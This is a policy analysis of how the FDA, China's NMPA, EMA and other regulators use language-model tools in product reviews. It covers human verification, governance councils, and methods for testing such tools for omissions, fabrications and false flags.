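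The FDA had begun to connect the two systems so that staff could ask questions about the data without uploading anything. "Now, Elsa sits on top of our data," Walsh said in the FDA's announcement. He expected Elsa to become the main way into the agency's systems "soon", so the connection was still incomplete in May. The new version of Elsa could also produce documents, analyse numbers, draw charts, turn scanned pages into searchable text, search large document collections, and run agents that staff had set up for their own purposes.

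Hogan Lovells' *FDA AI tool Elsa 4.0 and HALO unveiled* suggests that Elsa's link to HALO may matter more to companies than its new features. Suppose a chemist reviewing an application wants to know whether FDA has accepted a certain impurity before. With the older version, the chemist first had to find the earlier applications, possibly in several systems, then upload the relevant parts and ask Elsa to compare them. With Elsa connected to HALO, the chemist can type the question, and software finds the applications.

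A search across the whole agency could save considerable time. FDA officials said that staff used to spend about half their time gathering information from guidance, submissions and the history of earlier decisions, according to Skadden's *Report From FDLI Annual Meeting*. The search may also find an application that the chemist didn't know about and so wouldn't have uploaded, and it removes one likely cause of fabrication, the lack of the right document.

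Letting the software choose the files also changes the human check. A chemist who uploads four files knows what Elsa has to work with and has probably looked at them. When the software chooses, the chemist sees only the files it found. If Elsa answers that FDA has accepted the impurity three times, the chemist can open all three decisions and confirm it. But there may also be a fourth decision, a refusal, under a different chemical name. To rule that out, the chemist would have to run a separate search, which is the work the tool was supposed to save. In the earlier test on FDA's guidance documents, most of the wrong answers came from the search or the reading of tables, and a search has more chances to miss something in a larger collection.

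An error in shared data can also spread further. If a reviewer uploads a badly scanned table, the damage is usually limited to one conversation. If HALO stored a table without its footnote, every later question that drew on the table would start from the same incomplete text, but FDA would have to correct the table only once. The actual effect depends on whether Elsa reads the original pages or a stored extract, which FDA did not explain in the announcement.

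It is also unclear whether Elsa may use one company's confidential data when it helps review a competitor's product. Skadden raises the need for barriers between applicants' data. FDA has said since 2025 that its models are not trained on data that companies submit, so a dossier does not change the model itself. But a model can read a document to answer a question without training on it, and connecting Elsa to HALO is meant to make that easier. Reviewers have always carried knowledge from one application to the next, and comparing products can make decisions more consistent. However, software does this on a far larger scale, and a draft letter to one company could include a detail from another's file. FDA's announcement does not specify which parts of HALO a given employee or agent can search.

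FDA did not name the language model in Elsa 4.0. The first version ran in Amazon's cloud service for sensitive government data, according to Axios' *FDA launches agencywide AI tool* (2025), while the 2026 announcement places Elsa in a secure Google cloud. The model may not have changed with the cloud, but an outsider cannot assume that Elsa still uses Claude. Published tests of a particular model are therefore weak evidence of how well Elsa performs.

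Reviewers have also been piloting tools that search thousands of pages of a submission for contradictions and important data that an expert should examine, according to Hogan Lovells' *How FDA itself is using AI*. The tools are meant to reduce administrative work. But experts who concentrate on the flagged pages may read the rest less carefully and so be less likely to catch a problem that the software missed.

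### What FDA keeps for its staff

FDA's most recent statements call the technology "super intelligence", or SI. On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to use this term instead of "artificial intelligence" in official documents. The order gives SI the existing legal definition of AI, so both terms cover the same systems. FDA (2026) adopted the new term for new public documents on 16 November and is gradually updating older ones. Laws that use "artificial intelligence" keep their wording, and the order places no new duties on companies that apply to FDA. Anyone looking for FDA's policies on the technology now has to search for both terms.

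That day FDA (2026) also published a page with a section on its own use of AI, which begins "The FDA uses SI tools designed to help employees". FDA had also described Elsa as "designed to help employees" at its launch. Staff may use AI in an "assistive capacity" for reviews, inspections and investigations, according to the law firm Keller and Heckman in National Law Review's *FDA Publishes Update on Use of “Super Intelligence” in Human Foods Program* (2026). In a separate update on its food programme, FDA stated that AI outputs would inform its staff's scientific analysis and not replace it.

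FDA has made similar commitments since the launch of Elsa, but has described the human check in different ways.

| Date | Tool | What FDA said about people's role | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Elsa | Human experts make all regulatory decisions, and users are asked to verify the answers | Al-Faruque |
| December 2025 | Agents | Staff review and validate all outputs before using them in an official regulatory action | Tobacco Reporter |
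| May 2026 | Elsa 4.0 | Experts verify all inputs, analytic processes and "output implementation" | FDA |
| November 2026 | AI in general | Staff may use AI in an "assistive capacity" | National Law Review |

The first statement comes from notices that Elsa displayed to users, including a reminder that it was not a "decision maker". Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, gave a different impression in 2025 when he told the broadcaster Tucker Carlson that AI would soon be used to approve new drugs "very, very quickly", as Gizmodo reports. The FDA's own statements are more specific and consistent than Kennedy's interview remark, and all leave the decision with people.

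They are less clear about what the staff have to check. The December commitment applies to outputs that end up in an official action, such as a paragraph in a review report or a question to the applicant. But some outputs influence a review without appearing in any document. If Elsa finds no conflict between two parts of a dossier, the reviewer may move on. The answer has then determined what the reviewer did not read, but it leaves no text to validate. A finding of no conflict is also one of the hardest answers to check, as the earlier comparison of outputs showed.

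The May 2026 wording is broader and, taken literally, would close this gap, but it is hard to carry out. A reviewer can verify four inputs, but not all the inputs when Elsa has searched a platform that holds the whole agency's applications. A statistician can verify the "analytic processes" of a statistical program by reading the code and running it again. A language model leaves no comparable instructions that a person could follow from the question to the answer. Staff can check its sources and its conclusion, and they can repeat the analysis by other means. FDA has not said what else, if anything, it expects them to verify.

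These statements cover the first two parts of the Chinese rule, assistance by tools and checking by people, but not the third, a full record. In its announcements of Elsa, the agent tools and Elsa 4.0, FDA did not promise to record what a reviewer asked, what the tool retrieved or what the reviewer changed. Elsa may well keep such a log, since secure government systems commonly record what users do, but FDA has not presented it as part of the review process.

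### Two councils and a change of leadership

FDA has set up two agency-wide councils, one for its internal use of AI and one for policy on AI in the products it regulates. Akin Gump's *FDA Announces AI Councils Amid Calls for Greater Agency Transparency* (2025) relayed the first reports of them in July 2025, and FDA announced them on 28 August, according to Karlin-Smith's *New US FDA AI Councils Will Focus On Internal, External Policy* (2025). FDA described them in its November 2026 update as an internal operations council and an external policy council.

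The division makes sense because FDA can question a company about the AI it used to analyse a trial, but when FDA uses AI to review that trial, it has to decide whether its own tool is good enough. The internal council therefore matters more for Elsa.

Individual centres also have their own bodies. The drug centre has an AI Council that makes decisions and coordinates internal and external work, according to FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development*. It replaced a steering committee, a policy group and a staff network. Akin Gump noted reports that such existing councils would continue alongside the new ones. If a drug reviewer builds an agent that produces poor summaries, these descriptions do not make clear whether the drug centre's council or the agency's internal council would withdraw it.

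Citizen Portal's *FDA outlines AI governance, pilots* gives the agency-wide bodies slightly different names, the AI Internal Council and the AI Policy Council, and says FDA staff also have Google's Gemini Enterprise. Both details need confirmation because an AI system wrote this meeting summary, and the site warns that it may contain mistakes.

The FDA's leadership changed soon after the release of Elsa 4.0. Makary, who had set the pace of the programme, left in May 2026, and Kyle Diamantas became acting commissioner. BioSpace's *CBER, CDER directors work to right the ship* reports that the White House withdrew Heidi Overton, its nominee for the permanent post, in November, just before a committee vote. The drug centre and the centre for biological products, which covers vaccines and gene therapies, also got new directors in the spring, Michael Davis and Karim Mikhail. At least ten people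 had held those two posts between the start of 2025 and Makary's departure. Sridhar Mantha, who presented the AI programme to the lawyers' meeting in May, also held his post only in an acting capacity, as chief information officer.

Bilodeau (2026) wrote in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* that by July the turnover had made it uncertain how quickly FDA would carry out its AI strategy. The November pages suggest that the strategy has survived, since FDA still tells its staff they may use AI in reviews and the councils are still in place. But the pages are better evidence that the policy has continued than of how quickly FDA is carrying it out, and a tool that now connects to the agency's main data would be hard to remove in any case.

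### Optional use, training and disclosure

FDA has been clearest about whether staff have to use AI. Makary said in July 2025 that they did not, and in December FDA described the agent tools as "entirely optional". The link with HALO could make that choice less meaningful. If Elsa becomes the main way into the agency's data, as Walsh expected, reviewers who prefer not to use it will work more slowly unless they have another convenient way to reach the same files. The choice would also mean less if managers set deadlines on the assumption that everyone uses Elsa.

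Much less is public about training. Law360's *FDA's AI Launch Raises Training and Accuracy Concerns* quotes a commentator named Lee, who said after the launch, "We just don't have answers to any of those questions." FDA's announcements of Elsa, the agent tools and Elsa 4.0 do not mention any course that staff must complete before using them in a review. The need for one has grown with the tools. Staff who ask Elsa to summarise an uploaded report mainly have to know that the summary may be wrong, but those who build an agent have to understand how an error in the first step can affect all the others.

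The same three announcements do not state whether a reviewer must disclose AI use in the signed assessment. Skadden advises companies to check FDA's letters for reasoning that AI may have generated, which suggests that its lawyers do not expect FDA to label such passages. If an applicant received a question based on a misread table and knew that software had extracted the figure, it could point to the likely error at once instead of searching its own data for a nonexistent problem.

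FDA also gave no error rate for Elsa's summaries, comparisons or searches in those announcements, and did not explain how it tests a new version before release. It may have measured all of this internally. In November 2026, its parent department did report an error rate, below 5%, for an AI system that proposes redactions in public records, according to MeriTalk's *HHS Launches Searchable Records Portal, Tests AI for FOIA Reviews*. A single percentage would be less useful for Elsa, which does many different jobs. Reviewers would need separate figures for wrong values, invented sources and missing facts, because each calls for a different kind of check.

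## How China, Europe and other regulators divide the work

FDA could give all its staff the same tool because it is a single agency. China and the EU divide the work among many authorities. NMPA shares it with provincial regulators, and most of the people who assess medicines for the EU work for national agencies, not for EMA. These authorities have to decide which tasks to give to software, who builds the software and who is responsible for it.

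### NMPA and the provincial regulators

Under the Opinions, NMPA gives guidance while the provincial regulators divide up the development of tools, pilot them and share the results. NMPA wants to avoid paying repeatedly for the same cosmetics checker. It also plans a platform for managing models and algorithms. Cisema expects provincial procedures to become more standardised, which would help companies that deal with several provinces.

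When provinces share a tool, its errors affect all of them. For example, if one province builds a checker around an outdated list of banned ingredients, every province that adopts it may pass the same unsafe products. NMPA wants a responsible party for each application but does not specify whether that would be the province that built the checker or the one that used it.

Provincial staff will have less freedom than FDA staff, who may build their own agents. NMPA wants to prevent unapproved deployments and to keep confidential and sensitive information out of models that are not cleared for it. That would rule out pasting part of a dossier into a public chatbot, for example.

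The four kinds of work the provinces are to start with need very different amounts of judgement. A cosmetics filing needs little, but a reviewer of a Class II device may have to judge whether clinical data from an older blood pressure monitor also apply to a new one with a different cuff. Software can list the differences, but the reviewer still has to decide whether those differences affect the readings.

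There is little public evidence about AI use at the national level, where NMPA handles innovative drugs and Class III devices. Lei Ping, NMPA's deputy head, said in September 2026 that practical applications had made breakthroughs in several areas, 证券时报 reported. At the October meeting, NMPA called for "more intelligent" review and approval and for specialist staff, according to 证券时报. Neither report names a system or gives a number of users or an error rate, so Lei's claim is hard to assess.

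NMPA's 2024 list is more specific about how to divide the work. For drugs, software does preparatory work, such as comparing versions, so that reviewers can concentrate on professional judgement. It may also compare a change to a drug already on sale with the company's evidence that the change works as intended. For cosmetics, the software also produces a preliminary opinion on the filing, which an official can simply agree with instead of having to form a view from a list of differences.

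### Shanghai's tool for cosmetics filings

Shanghai has already built a tool for one of the four priority areas. The city's regulator says in its annual report for 2025 that it was running an AI-assisted system for examining cosmetics filings on a trial basis. The report lists six functions (preliminary review, matching, recognition, assignment, parallel processing and analysis) and an improved interface, but does not explain them. Judging by NMPA's list, recognition and matching probably mean reading the packaging and comparing it with the draft label.

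The regulator has plenty of work for such a tool. Companies filed 20,775 domestic and 6,691 imported ordinary cosmetics for the first time in 2025. Officials carried out 16,757 technical checks on domestic products and 6,788 on imported ones, a total of 23,545, or about 94 per working day. Checks on imported products outnumbered new filings, so some must have covered earlier filings or repeated earlier checks. The figures therefore do not show what share of new products officials examined.

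The time the tool saves depends on what officials do with its output. If a check takes 40 minutes without the tool and re-checking the tool's findings takes 10, the saving over 23,545 checks would be about 11,800 hours a year. Most of that saving would disappear if officials read the whole filing again to look for omissions.

These technical checks take place after filing, so an error by the tool could leave a faulty product on sale, whereas an error in the review of a new drug could allow one onto the market. Cosmetics are therefore a reasonable place to begin, as long as officials can find and correct the mistakes later. The regulator also spot-checked the quality of 160 filings in 2025. A similar sample of filings in which the tool had found no problems would give a first estimate of how many problems it misses.

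The annual report gives no such estimate. It also doesn't state how many of the year's checks involved the tool, how much time it saved or who signs the result. If filings improve in 2026, the tool may not be the reason, because Shanghai's regulator also published a notebook of common filing mistakes and a table companies can use to check their own documents. The regulator's training on safety assessments also reached half of the city's active cosmetics companies.

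Shanghai has given more publicity to AI in inspections. At a national conference in September 2025, it presented an AI tool for supervising drug production sites, according to its chronicle of the year. NMPA also selected a Shanghai-led project on supervising online sales. Neither helps officials decide on drug applications.

### Faster reviews without AI in Beijing and Fujian

Beijing has used ordinary software to change how it licenses Class II devices. In November 2024, the city introduced a system that lets companies submit applications, receive requests for corrections and look up their certificates online. The system also includes help before the regulator formally accepts an application and an early look at corrected documents. Beijing's regulator says the system has shortened handling times, but does not say by how much, and does not describe it as AI.

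Both services deal with problems before they delay an application. If a company has left out a test report, an official can point this out before the formal procedure begins.

Fujian province has set larger targets, also without mentioning AI. In a plan from August 2025, eleven provincial and customs authorities proposed to cut technical review from 200 working days to 60 for major changes to drugs already on sale, if the changes require inspection and testing. These changes are more serious than the filed changes in the Opinions. The limit for testing would fall from 60 working days to 30. Fujian planned to train more reviewers and was seeking a place in a national pilot scheme for these applications. Shanghai, which was already preparing for the pilot in January 2025, offered companies help before they applied.

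Reforms like these make it hard to measure what AI adds. Suppose Fujian meets its target and then introduces a tool that saves another 10 days. A comparison with the old 200-day limit would show a saving of 150 days, only 10 of them due to the tool. A fair test would compare similar applications under the same procedure, some reviewed with the tool and some without.

### EMA and the national agencies

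For most new medicines in the EU, assessors from two national agencies lead the assessment and write the reports. An EMA committee, made up mainly of experts from the member states, adopts an opinion. The assessors work on their own agencies' computers, so they can use a tool on EMA's systems only if EMA opens it to the national agencies.

EMA's Scientific Explorer is an AI-supported tool that lets regulators across the EU search scientific information from their agencies' past work. The assessor still decides whether an earlier case is relevant, for example whether a trial design that EMA accepted for one rare disease suits another.

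In September 2024 EMA and the Heads of Medicines Agencies, the network of national regulators, published guiding principles on language models for their staff. Under the principles, staff should be careful about what information they enter, think critically and cross-check the output, keep learning how the models work, and know whom to consult when something goes wrong. Agencies should define which uses they permit, train their staff and monitor the risks. Each agency can set its own limits, so the tasks for which assessors may use a model can differ between countries.

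EMA's principles start with the individual user, who has to cross-check what the model produces, while the Opinions from China's NMPA start with the organisation, which has to approve the tool and define who answers for it. Each approach helps where the other is weaker. An assessor can notice that a summary contradicts a table, but cannot find out alone whether the software drops footnotes from all tables. The unit that runs the software can test for this, but it will not notice every bad summary.

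EMA and the national agencies also have a joint work plan for data and AI, published in May 2025, which runs to 2028 and includes guidance, shared tools, training and experiments. In December 2025, the European Parliament and the member states reached a provisional deal on new EU medicines legislation. EMA has described the legislation as accommodating wider use of AI in regulatory decision-making, but that description does not specify which tasks software may take over. The EU AI Act, a general law on AI, applies separately.

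### Britain, Canada and South Africa

Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) said in its April 2024 AI strategy that it was considering machine learning for a first check of whether the documents in applications to sell medicines were complete and of adequate quality. Human assessors would still carry out the scientific assessment. The first check is close to the completeness check on NMPA's list, although "quality" leaves more room for interpretation. Software can check that a stability report has all its sections, but a chemist has to judge whether the company tested enough batches.

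In Canada, the human role depends on the stakes. The government's Directive on Automated Decision-Making applies to federal departments, including Health Canada, which regulates medicines. It covers software that makes an administrative decision or helps an official make one. The department first answers questions about the system, and the answers place it at one of four levels of impact. Software may decide without direct human involvement at the two lower levels, but a person must make the final decision at the two higher levels.

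The three-part Chinese rule makes no such distinction, and requires a human to re-check a filing for a moisturiser as well as one for a cancer drug. A uniform rule is easy to understand, and nobody can escape it by rating a system too low. But it also makes people spend time on output that is rarely wrong, which leaves them less for difficult cases. The Canadian approach saves that time, but a department may underestimate the harm a mistake could do. The directive may also not cover a tool that only finds guidelines for a reviewer, even though a missed guideline can affect the decision.

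South Africa's regulator has less elaborate rules but better published evidence. Danks and colleagues reported the errors that LEXI, the risk-scoring tool for generic medicines, made in both directions. The test was too small to give a reliable error rate, but assessors can learn from it what kind of mistake to expect.

### How the arrangements compare

The table distinguishes plans from pilots and routine use. "Disclosed" means that the public can learn that a regulator uses or plans to use AI. It does not mean that a company can find out whether the regulator used AI in reviewing its application.

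| Regulator and status | Work given to tools | Work kept for people | Who signs or decides | Disclosed? | Results published? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NMPA, national policy: **plan** | Classification, assignment, document checks, search, draft reports | Re-checking the output | The regulator; the party responsible for each tool is still to be defined | Yes, in the Opinions | No figures in the autumn 2026 news reports |
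| Shanghai, cosmetics filings: **pilot** | Preliminary review, matching, recognition, assignment, analysis | Not specified | Not specified | Yes, in the annual report | Number of checks, but no results for the tool |
| FDA, Elsa: **routine use** | Search, summaries, comparisons, drafts | Validating output and making decisions | FDA staff | Yes, in general announcements | Share of staff using it, but no error rate at launch |
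| EMA and national agencies, Scientific Explorer: **routine use** | Search of earlier scientific information | Judging relevance and assessing the medicine | National assessors write, EMA's committee adopts the opinion, the Commission decides | Yes, in general descriptions | Progress of the wider programme |
| MHRA, medicine applications: **plan** (2024) | First check of completeness and quality | Scientific assessment | MHRA | Yes, in its strategy | None in the strategy |
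| Health Canada: **rule in force**, covering any qualifying tool | Depends on the level of impact | Final decision at the two higher levels | An official at the higher levels | The directive requires a published impact assessment | The directive requires information on effectiveness |
| South Africa, LEXI: **pilot** | Risk scores for generic medicines | Assessment of the dossier | The regulator | Yes, in a study | Yes, including errors |

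The Canadian entry describes what departments must do, and is not evidence that Health Canada uses AI to review drugs. It is useful for comparison because the directive makes publication mandatory. The other regulators in the table have mostly chosen what to disclose, and they have disclosed far more about what their tools are for than about how often the tools fail.

### Where AI may not do the checking

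NMPA restricts AI more strictly in online pharmacies than among its own reviewers. Its guidelines on the online sale of prescription drugs prohibit AI from reviewing prescriptions and reserve this work for licensed pharmacists, according to Fineline Cube's *NMPA Issues Comprehensive Guidelines for Online Prescription Drug Retail*. This account is second-hand but plausible, because China's 2022 rules on online medical consultations already prohibited using AI to generate prescriptions automatically.

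The ban does not limit AI in the regulator's own work, because the guidelines apply to pharmacies and sales platforms. A pharmacist who reviews a prescription checks whether a particular patient should receive a drug, whereas a drug reviewer judges whether a company may sell it. The guidelines do not exclude all software, since Fineline Cube reports that platforms must use technical means to detect and block prescriptions written by AI. It is less clear whether a pharmacist may use a program that warns of dangerous drug combinations. The answer would depend on the Chinese wording of the ban, which Fineline Cube paraphrases but does not quote.

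NMPA treats the two kinds of work differently, perhaps because a pharmacist's check is often the last one before the patient takes the drug. A mistake there can cause harm within hours. A drug review passes through several reviewers and senior staff, so there are more chances to catch an error, but one that they all miss can affect far more patients.

According to Fineline Cube, the guidelines also require the number of prescriptions each pharmacist reviews in a day to stay within a reasonable range, to protect the quality of the checks. NMPA's Opinions set no such limit on how many AI results an official may re-check in a day.

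## How a tool is tested, admitted and withdrawn

In the Opinions, NMPA tells regulators to check that their models, and the applications they build on them, are effective and reliable. It promises technical standards for these checks but doesn't yet give a method, sample size or pass mark. A province that wants to test a tool before then has to design the test itself.

### Building a test from past applications

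A regulator's own archive is the best source of test cases. For each past application, it holds the company's original dossier and the reviewers' letters asking for corrections. Testers can run the tool on the dossier and compare its flags with the reviewers' requests. For cosmetics filings, NMPA's 2024 list already includes the kinds of deficiency to test, such as a file the company didn't upload or packaging that differs from the draft label. If the archive has too few examples of one kind, testers can make more by removing a file or altering a label in a sound filing. They should report these results separately, because a deficiency made for a test is often easier to spot than a real one.

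Old letters are an imperfect answer key because they list only what reviewers noticed. If the tool found a deficiency that everyone had overlooked, a correct finding would be scored as a false flag. Several experts therefore need to review each case independently and agree on the answers before they see the tool's output. Reaching agreement can be hard. Proestel and colleagues report that when three clinicians at FDA scored a search tool's answers about guidance documents, their agreement was only moderate, at 0.55 on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is complete agreement. The clinicians then discussed their differences and settled on a final score for each answer.

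The choice of answer key can change a tool's score considerably. Shin and colleagues had GPT-4o extract nine facts, such as the number of participants and the funder, from each of 15 trial protocols. One of the researchers checked the answers and found 95% correct against the protocols, but only 80% correct against ClinicalTrials.gov, the US trial register. The participant numbers differed because a protocol gives the planned number and the register gives the number who took part.

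Sometimes the tool is right when the key is wrong. For one device, Li and colleagues preferred GPT-4.1's answer to the earlier human label. Correcting such a label is reasonable, but if testers recheck only the cases where the tool disagrees with the key, their corrections can only raise the tool's score. They also need to recheck some cases where the two agree.

The tool must not have seen the test answers beforehand. In *FDARxBench*, Xiong, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked ten language models factual questions about US drug labels without showing them the labels. The models still answered 22% correctly on average, and Claude Opus 4.6 answered 37%, presumably from memory or good guesses. A test on published approvals may therefore partly measure what a model has memorized. Testing on unpublished dossiers avoids this, as long as testers also remove the old review letters from the collection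 the tool searches.

### Counting fabrications and omissions separately

Testers who score a tool only for correctness can miss most of what it leaves out. *Human-AI Collaboration Increases Efficiency in Regulatory Writing* (2025) assessed AI-drafted summaries for two applications to start testing a drug in people. Companies use this tool, not regulators, but both need summaries of the same kinds of study. Correctness was above 89% in every part of both applications, but completeness in the toxicology summaries was only 32% in one application and 59% in the other. Every summary that should have mentioned the analysis of the dose formulations left it out. That analysis confirms how much drug the animals' doses contained.

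To count omissions, experts have to list the facts that a good summary of each dossier must contain, and they have to do so before reading the tool's version. The two error rates then have different denominators:

omission rate = listed facts missing from the output / all listed facts

fabrication rate = unsupported statements in the output / all statements in the output

Proestel and colleagues grouped answers with incorrect information and answers with no relevant information in their lowest category. That category made up 13.4% of the answers in their main test, and another 17.0% were partly correct. A reviewer needs to know which kind of failure to expect, because a false answer may be harder to notice than an irrelevant one.

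Averages can also hide differences between types of material. In the same test, 1 of 26 answers to yes-or-no questions fell into the lowest category, compared with 4 of 9 answers that depended on a table. *Large Language Models in Adverse Drug Reaction Detection and Pharmacovigilance* reviews a study of FDA drug labels in which extraction worked well but depended substantially on how consistently the labels were formatted. A regulator should therefore report results separately for each product type and, where dossiers contain more than one language, for each language. A tool that reads a Chinese device manual well may do worse on the foreign original or on a poor translation of it. Each group also needs enough cases, because with only nine questions about tables, the true failure rate could be anywhere from about 19% to 73%.

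### Sensitivity, specificity and false flags

For a tool that flags deficiencies, three measures matter most:

- Sensitivity is the share of deficient sections that the tool flags.
- Specificity is the share of sound sections that it leaves unflagged.
- The share of flags that are correct, which statisticians call the positive predictive value, is the number of deficient sections among those flagged divided by the number flagged.

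In a dossier with 1,000 sections, 20 of them deficient, a tool with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95% would find 18 of the deficient sections. It would also flag 49 of the 980 sound ones, or 5%.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deficient | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Sound | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

Only 18 of the 67 flags are correct, or about 27%. Most are false, even though the tool's figures look excellent, because sound sections are so much more common than deficient ones. A specificity of 99% would cut the false flags to about 10 and make about 65% of flags correct. Perfect sensitivity would raise the share of correct flags to only 29%, or 20 out of 69.

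Whether 49 false flags are too many depends on how long each takes to dismiss. At five minutes each, they would take a reviewer about four hours, which may be worthwhile to find 18 real problems. The two missed sections are more worrying, because they are among the 933 that the tool did not flag.

Overall accuracy is a poor guide here. The tool classifies 949 of the 1,000 sections correctly, or 94.9%, but a tool that never flagged anything would score 98%.

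The share of a tool's flags that are correct depends heavily on how common deficiencies are in the material it checks. In *An automated approach to improve clinical trial registration*, Ying, Ninan and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI models to find incompletely defined trial outcomes on ClinicalTrials.gov. An outcome is what a trial measures, and "pain" is incomplete unless the entry also names the scale. In the original registrations of 75 trials, people judged 87% of 538 outcomes to be incomplete. The software had a sensitivity of 91% and a specificity of 88%, and 98% of its flags were correct. A developer could truthfully advertise that 98% to a regulator, but with the same sensitivity and specificity, only about 13% of flags would be correct in the dossier above, where 2% of sections are deficient.

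Sensitivity can change too. In the latest registrations of the same trials, only about a quarter of the outcomes were incomplete, and sensitivity fell to 67%. The remaining gaps were probably subtler, because the trial teams had already filled in the obvious ones. A regulator that tests a tool only on first submissions may therefore overestimate its sensitivity on amended ones.

### How little a clean test proves

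Now suppose that a tool finds every deficiency in a test. If its true miss rate is *p* and the cases are independent, the chance that it misses none of *n* deficient cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper 95% bound is the miss rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. If the tool misses none of 60 deficient cases, it could still be missing up to 5% of deficiencies. Lowering that bound to 1% takes 300 deficient cases with no misses.

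Only deficiencies count towards *n*. The 1,000-section dossier contains 20, so even a perfect result on it would leave a bound of about 14%. The cases should also be as varied as the real work. Three hundred deficiencies from ten dossiers by the same company are much weaker evidence than 300 from different companies.

FDA's test of its guidance search shows that a short test can miss a model's errors. Proestel and colleagues first gave five models ten questions each. GPT-4 Turbo made no errors, so they chose it for the main test, where 15 of its 112 answers were wrong or irrelevant. A model with that failure rate has about a 24% chance of answering ten questions without a failure. Picking the best of five models makes a lucky result even more likely, so FDA was right to test the chosen model on new questions.

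A busy regulator can fairly quickly collect 300 examples of a common deficiency, such as a missing test report, but it may never have 300 examples of a serious safety signal that a company buried in a table. For such rare problems, no feasible test can show the tool is safe to rely on, so a reviewer still has to read the evidence.

### Published tests on regulatory documents

The largest published test concerns drug labels, the official documents that tell doctors how to use a medicine. FDA staff compare these labels when assessing generic drugs. Xiong and colleagues, some of whom work at the FDA, built 17,223 questions from 700 labels. Some questions required facts from one section of a label, others required combining facts from two sections, and 3,935 were about something the label didn't mention.

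When the models had the whole label, they correctly answered an average of 53% of the single-section questions and 40% of the two-section questions. When they received only the passages they needed, the scores rose to roughly 80% for single-section questions and between 65% and 82% for two-section questions. The models could use the right passage fairly well but had trouble finding it, and scores fell as labels grew longer. A typical label has a few thousand words, a tiny fraction of the length of a dossier.

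Claude Opus 4.6 answered 23% of the unanswerable questions, which tested for fabrication, while none of the other nine models answered more than 4%. But Claude Opus 4.6 was also the least likely to decline a single-section question whose answer was in the label (11%, against 21% for GPT-5.2). A tool can achieve a low fabrication rate by refusing to answer, so testers have to count unnecessary refusals too.

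The scores for correct answers are probably too low. A language model graded the answers, and the researchers checked its grades against human judgements on a small sample. On 19 single-section questions, people also accepted every answer the model accepted, but the model rejected a third of the answers that people considered correct. The reference answers came from short passages, so the model could mark a fuller answer wrong.

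Xiong and colleagues also tested the search step separately. Keyword search ranked the right passages first more often than embeddings did, perhaps because labels use standard wording. A combination of the two did best, but for single-section questions its first ten results contained only 81% of the passages needed. If a regulator tests only the final answers, it can't tell whether to replace the language model or repair the search.

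When judging an extraction tool, it is useful to know how often people doing the same task agree with one another. Li and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to extract facts from FDA's public summaries of its device decisions. On one group of facts, the model agreed with human annotators about 80% of the time, while the annotators agreed with one another about 86% of the time. Some of the model's apparent errors therefore come from ambiguous documents. Models also make plain mistakes. In the protocol test by Shin and colleagues, GPT-4o placed a US trial in Japan, apparently because some participants were of Japanese descent.

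Version comparison produced the best results. Ying and colleagues compared the original and latest registrations for 150 trials, and the software found 195 of the 203 outcomes that had disappeared. Models often failed to notice deleted lines in the AbsenceBench test, but this software matched outcomes in pairs, so a deleted outcome showed up as one without a match. Ying and colleagues had to replace one trial, with 45 outcomes, because it was too long for the models. The replacement hardly affects the result, but a regulator can't replace a long dossier with a shorter one.

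| Task | Source and model | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about drug labels | Xiong and colleagues, ten models including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 | 17,223 questions | On average 53% correct for one section, 40% for two |
| Questions about FDA guidance | Proestel and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo | 112 questions | 70% fully correct, 17% partly correct, 13% wrong or irrelevant |
| Number of study sites in device summaries | Li and colleagues, GPT-4.1 | 130 devices, then 78 more | 82% agreement with people in both samples |
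| Nine facts from trial protocols | Shin and colleagues, GPT-4o | 15 protocols | 95% correct against the protocols |
| Incomplete outcomes in a trial register | Ying and colleagues, GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini | 538 outcomes | Sensitivity 91%, specificity 88% |
| Outcomes removed from the register | Ying and colleagues, the same models | 203 removed outcomes | 96% found |

Newer models have superseded all those in the table and would probably score higher. The documents were also much shorter than a full dossier, and the sources were in English, so the results provide little direct evidence about a tool that reads Chinese applications. None of the tests used complete dossiers with the original review letters, which regulators already have but outside researchers can rarely obtain.

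### Approval before use and the filing of models

NMPA wants a dedicated body to examine tools before deployment. This body would coordinate the admission of new models, a security review, and a check that each intended use complies with the rules. Because the compliance check covers the use as well as the model, a regulator could clear a model to compare cosmetics packaging with draft labels without clearing it to summarise toxicology studies.

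NMPA mentions the validation of effectiveness and reliability separately, alongside the filing of models and algorithms, but doesn't say that a tool must pass this validation before staff may use it. On a narrow reading, a province could approve a tool as secure and compliant without knowing how many deficiencies it misses. The promised standards could prevent this by requiring each approval to specify the task, the product types, the version tested and the highest acceptable miss rate.

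The word for filing, 备案, is the same one that NMPA uses for ordinary cosmetics, where officials mainly check that the papers are complete. If filing a model works the same way, a place on the register will show that the regulator knows about the model, but not that it is accurate.

NMPA has not listed what the filing must contain. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* lists what reports on clinical language models should include, and most of the items would also suit a regulator's filing. The list covers the model's name and version, the test dates, the prompts, the documents searched, the evaluators' qualifications, the model's known failure modes and the results for subgroups. With such a file, a second province could see whether the first had tested the tool on blood pressure monitors or only on bandages, and then test only what was missing.

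### A fresh test after each update

The Opinions contain no express rule on retesting a tool after an update. Such a rule matters because a newer model isn't always better at a particular task. In tests by Xiong and colleagues, GPT-5.2 scored 42% on questions that combined two sections of a label, compared with 46% for its predecessor, GPT-5.1. It also declined to answer more of the answerable ones, 37% compared with 31%.

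Switching to another company's model can change results far more. *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance* used three models to check whether published trials followed CONSORT, a standard for reporting randomised trials. The average compliance score was 80.8% with ChatGPT-4o, 64.4% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 54.7% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. These averages don't show which model was right. But if a regulator flagged every trial that scored below 60%, switching from ChatGPT-4o to Claude Sonnet 4.6 would probably flag many more of the same trials.

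FDA made such a change when it moved Elsa from Anthropic's Claude to Google's Gemini, as Athni reports in *US Food and Drug Administration Shifts to AI-Enhanced Regulatory Review*. Complaints and praise from 2025 are therefore weak evidence of how well the current version works.

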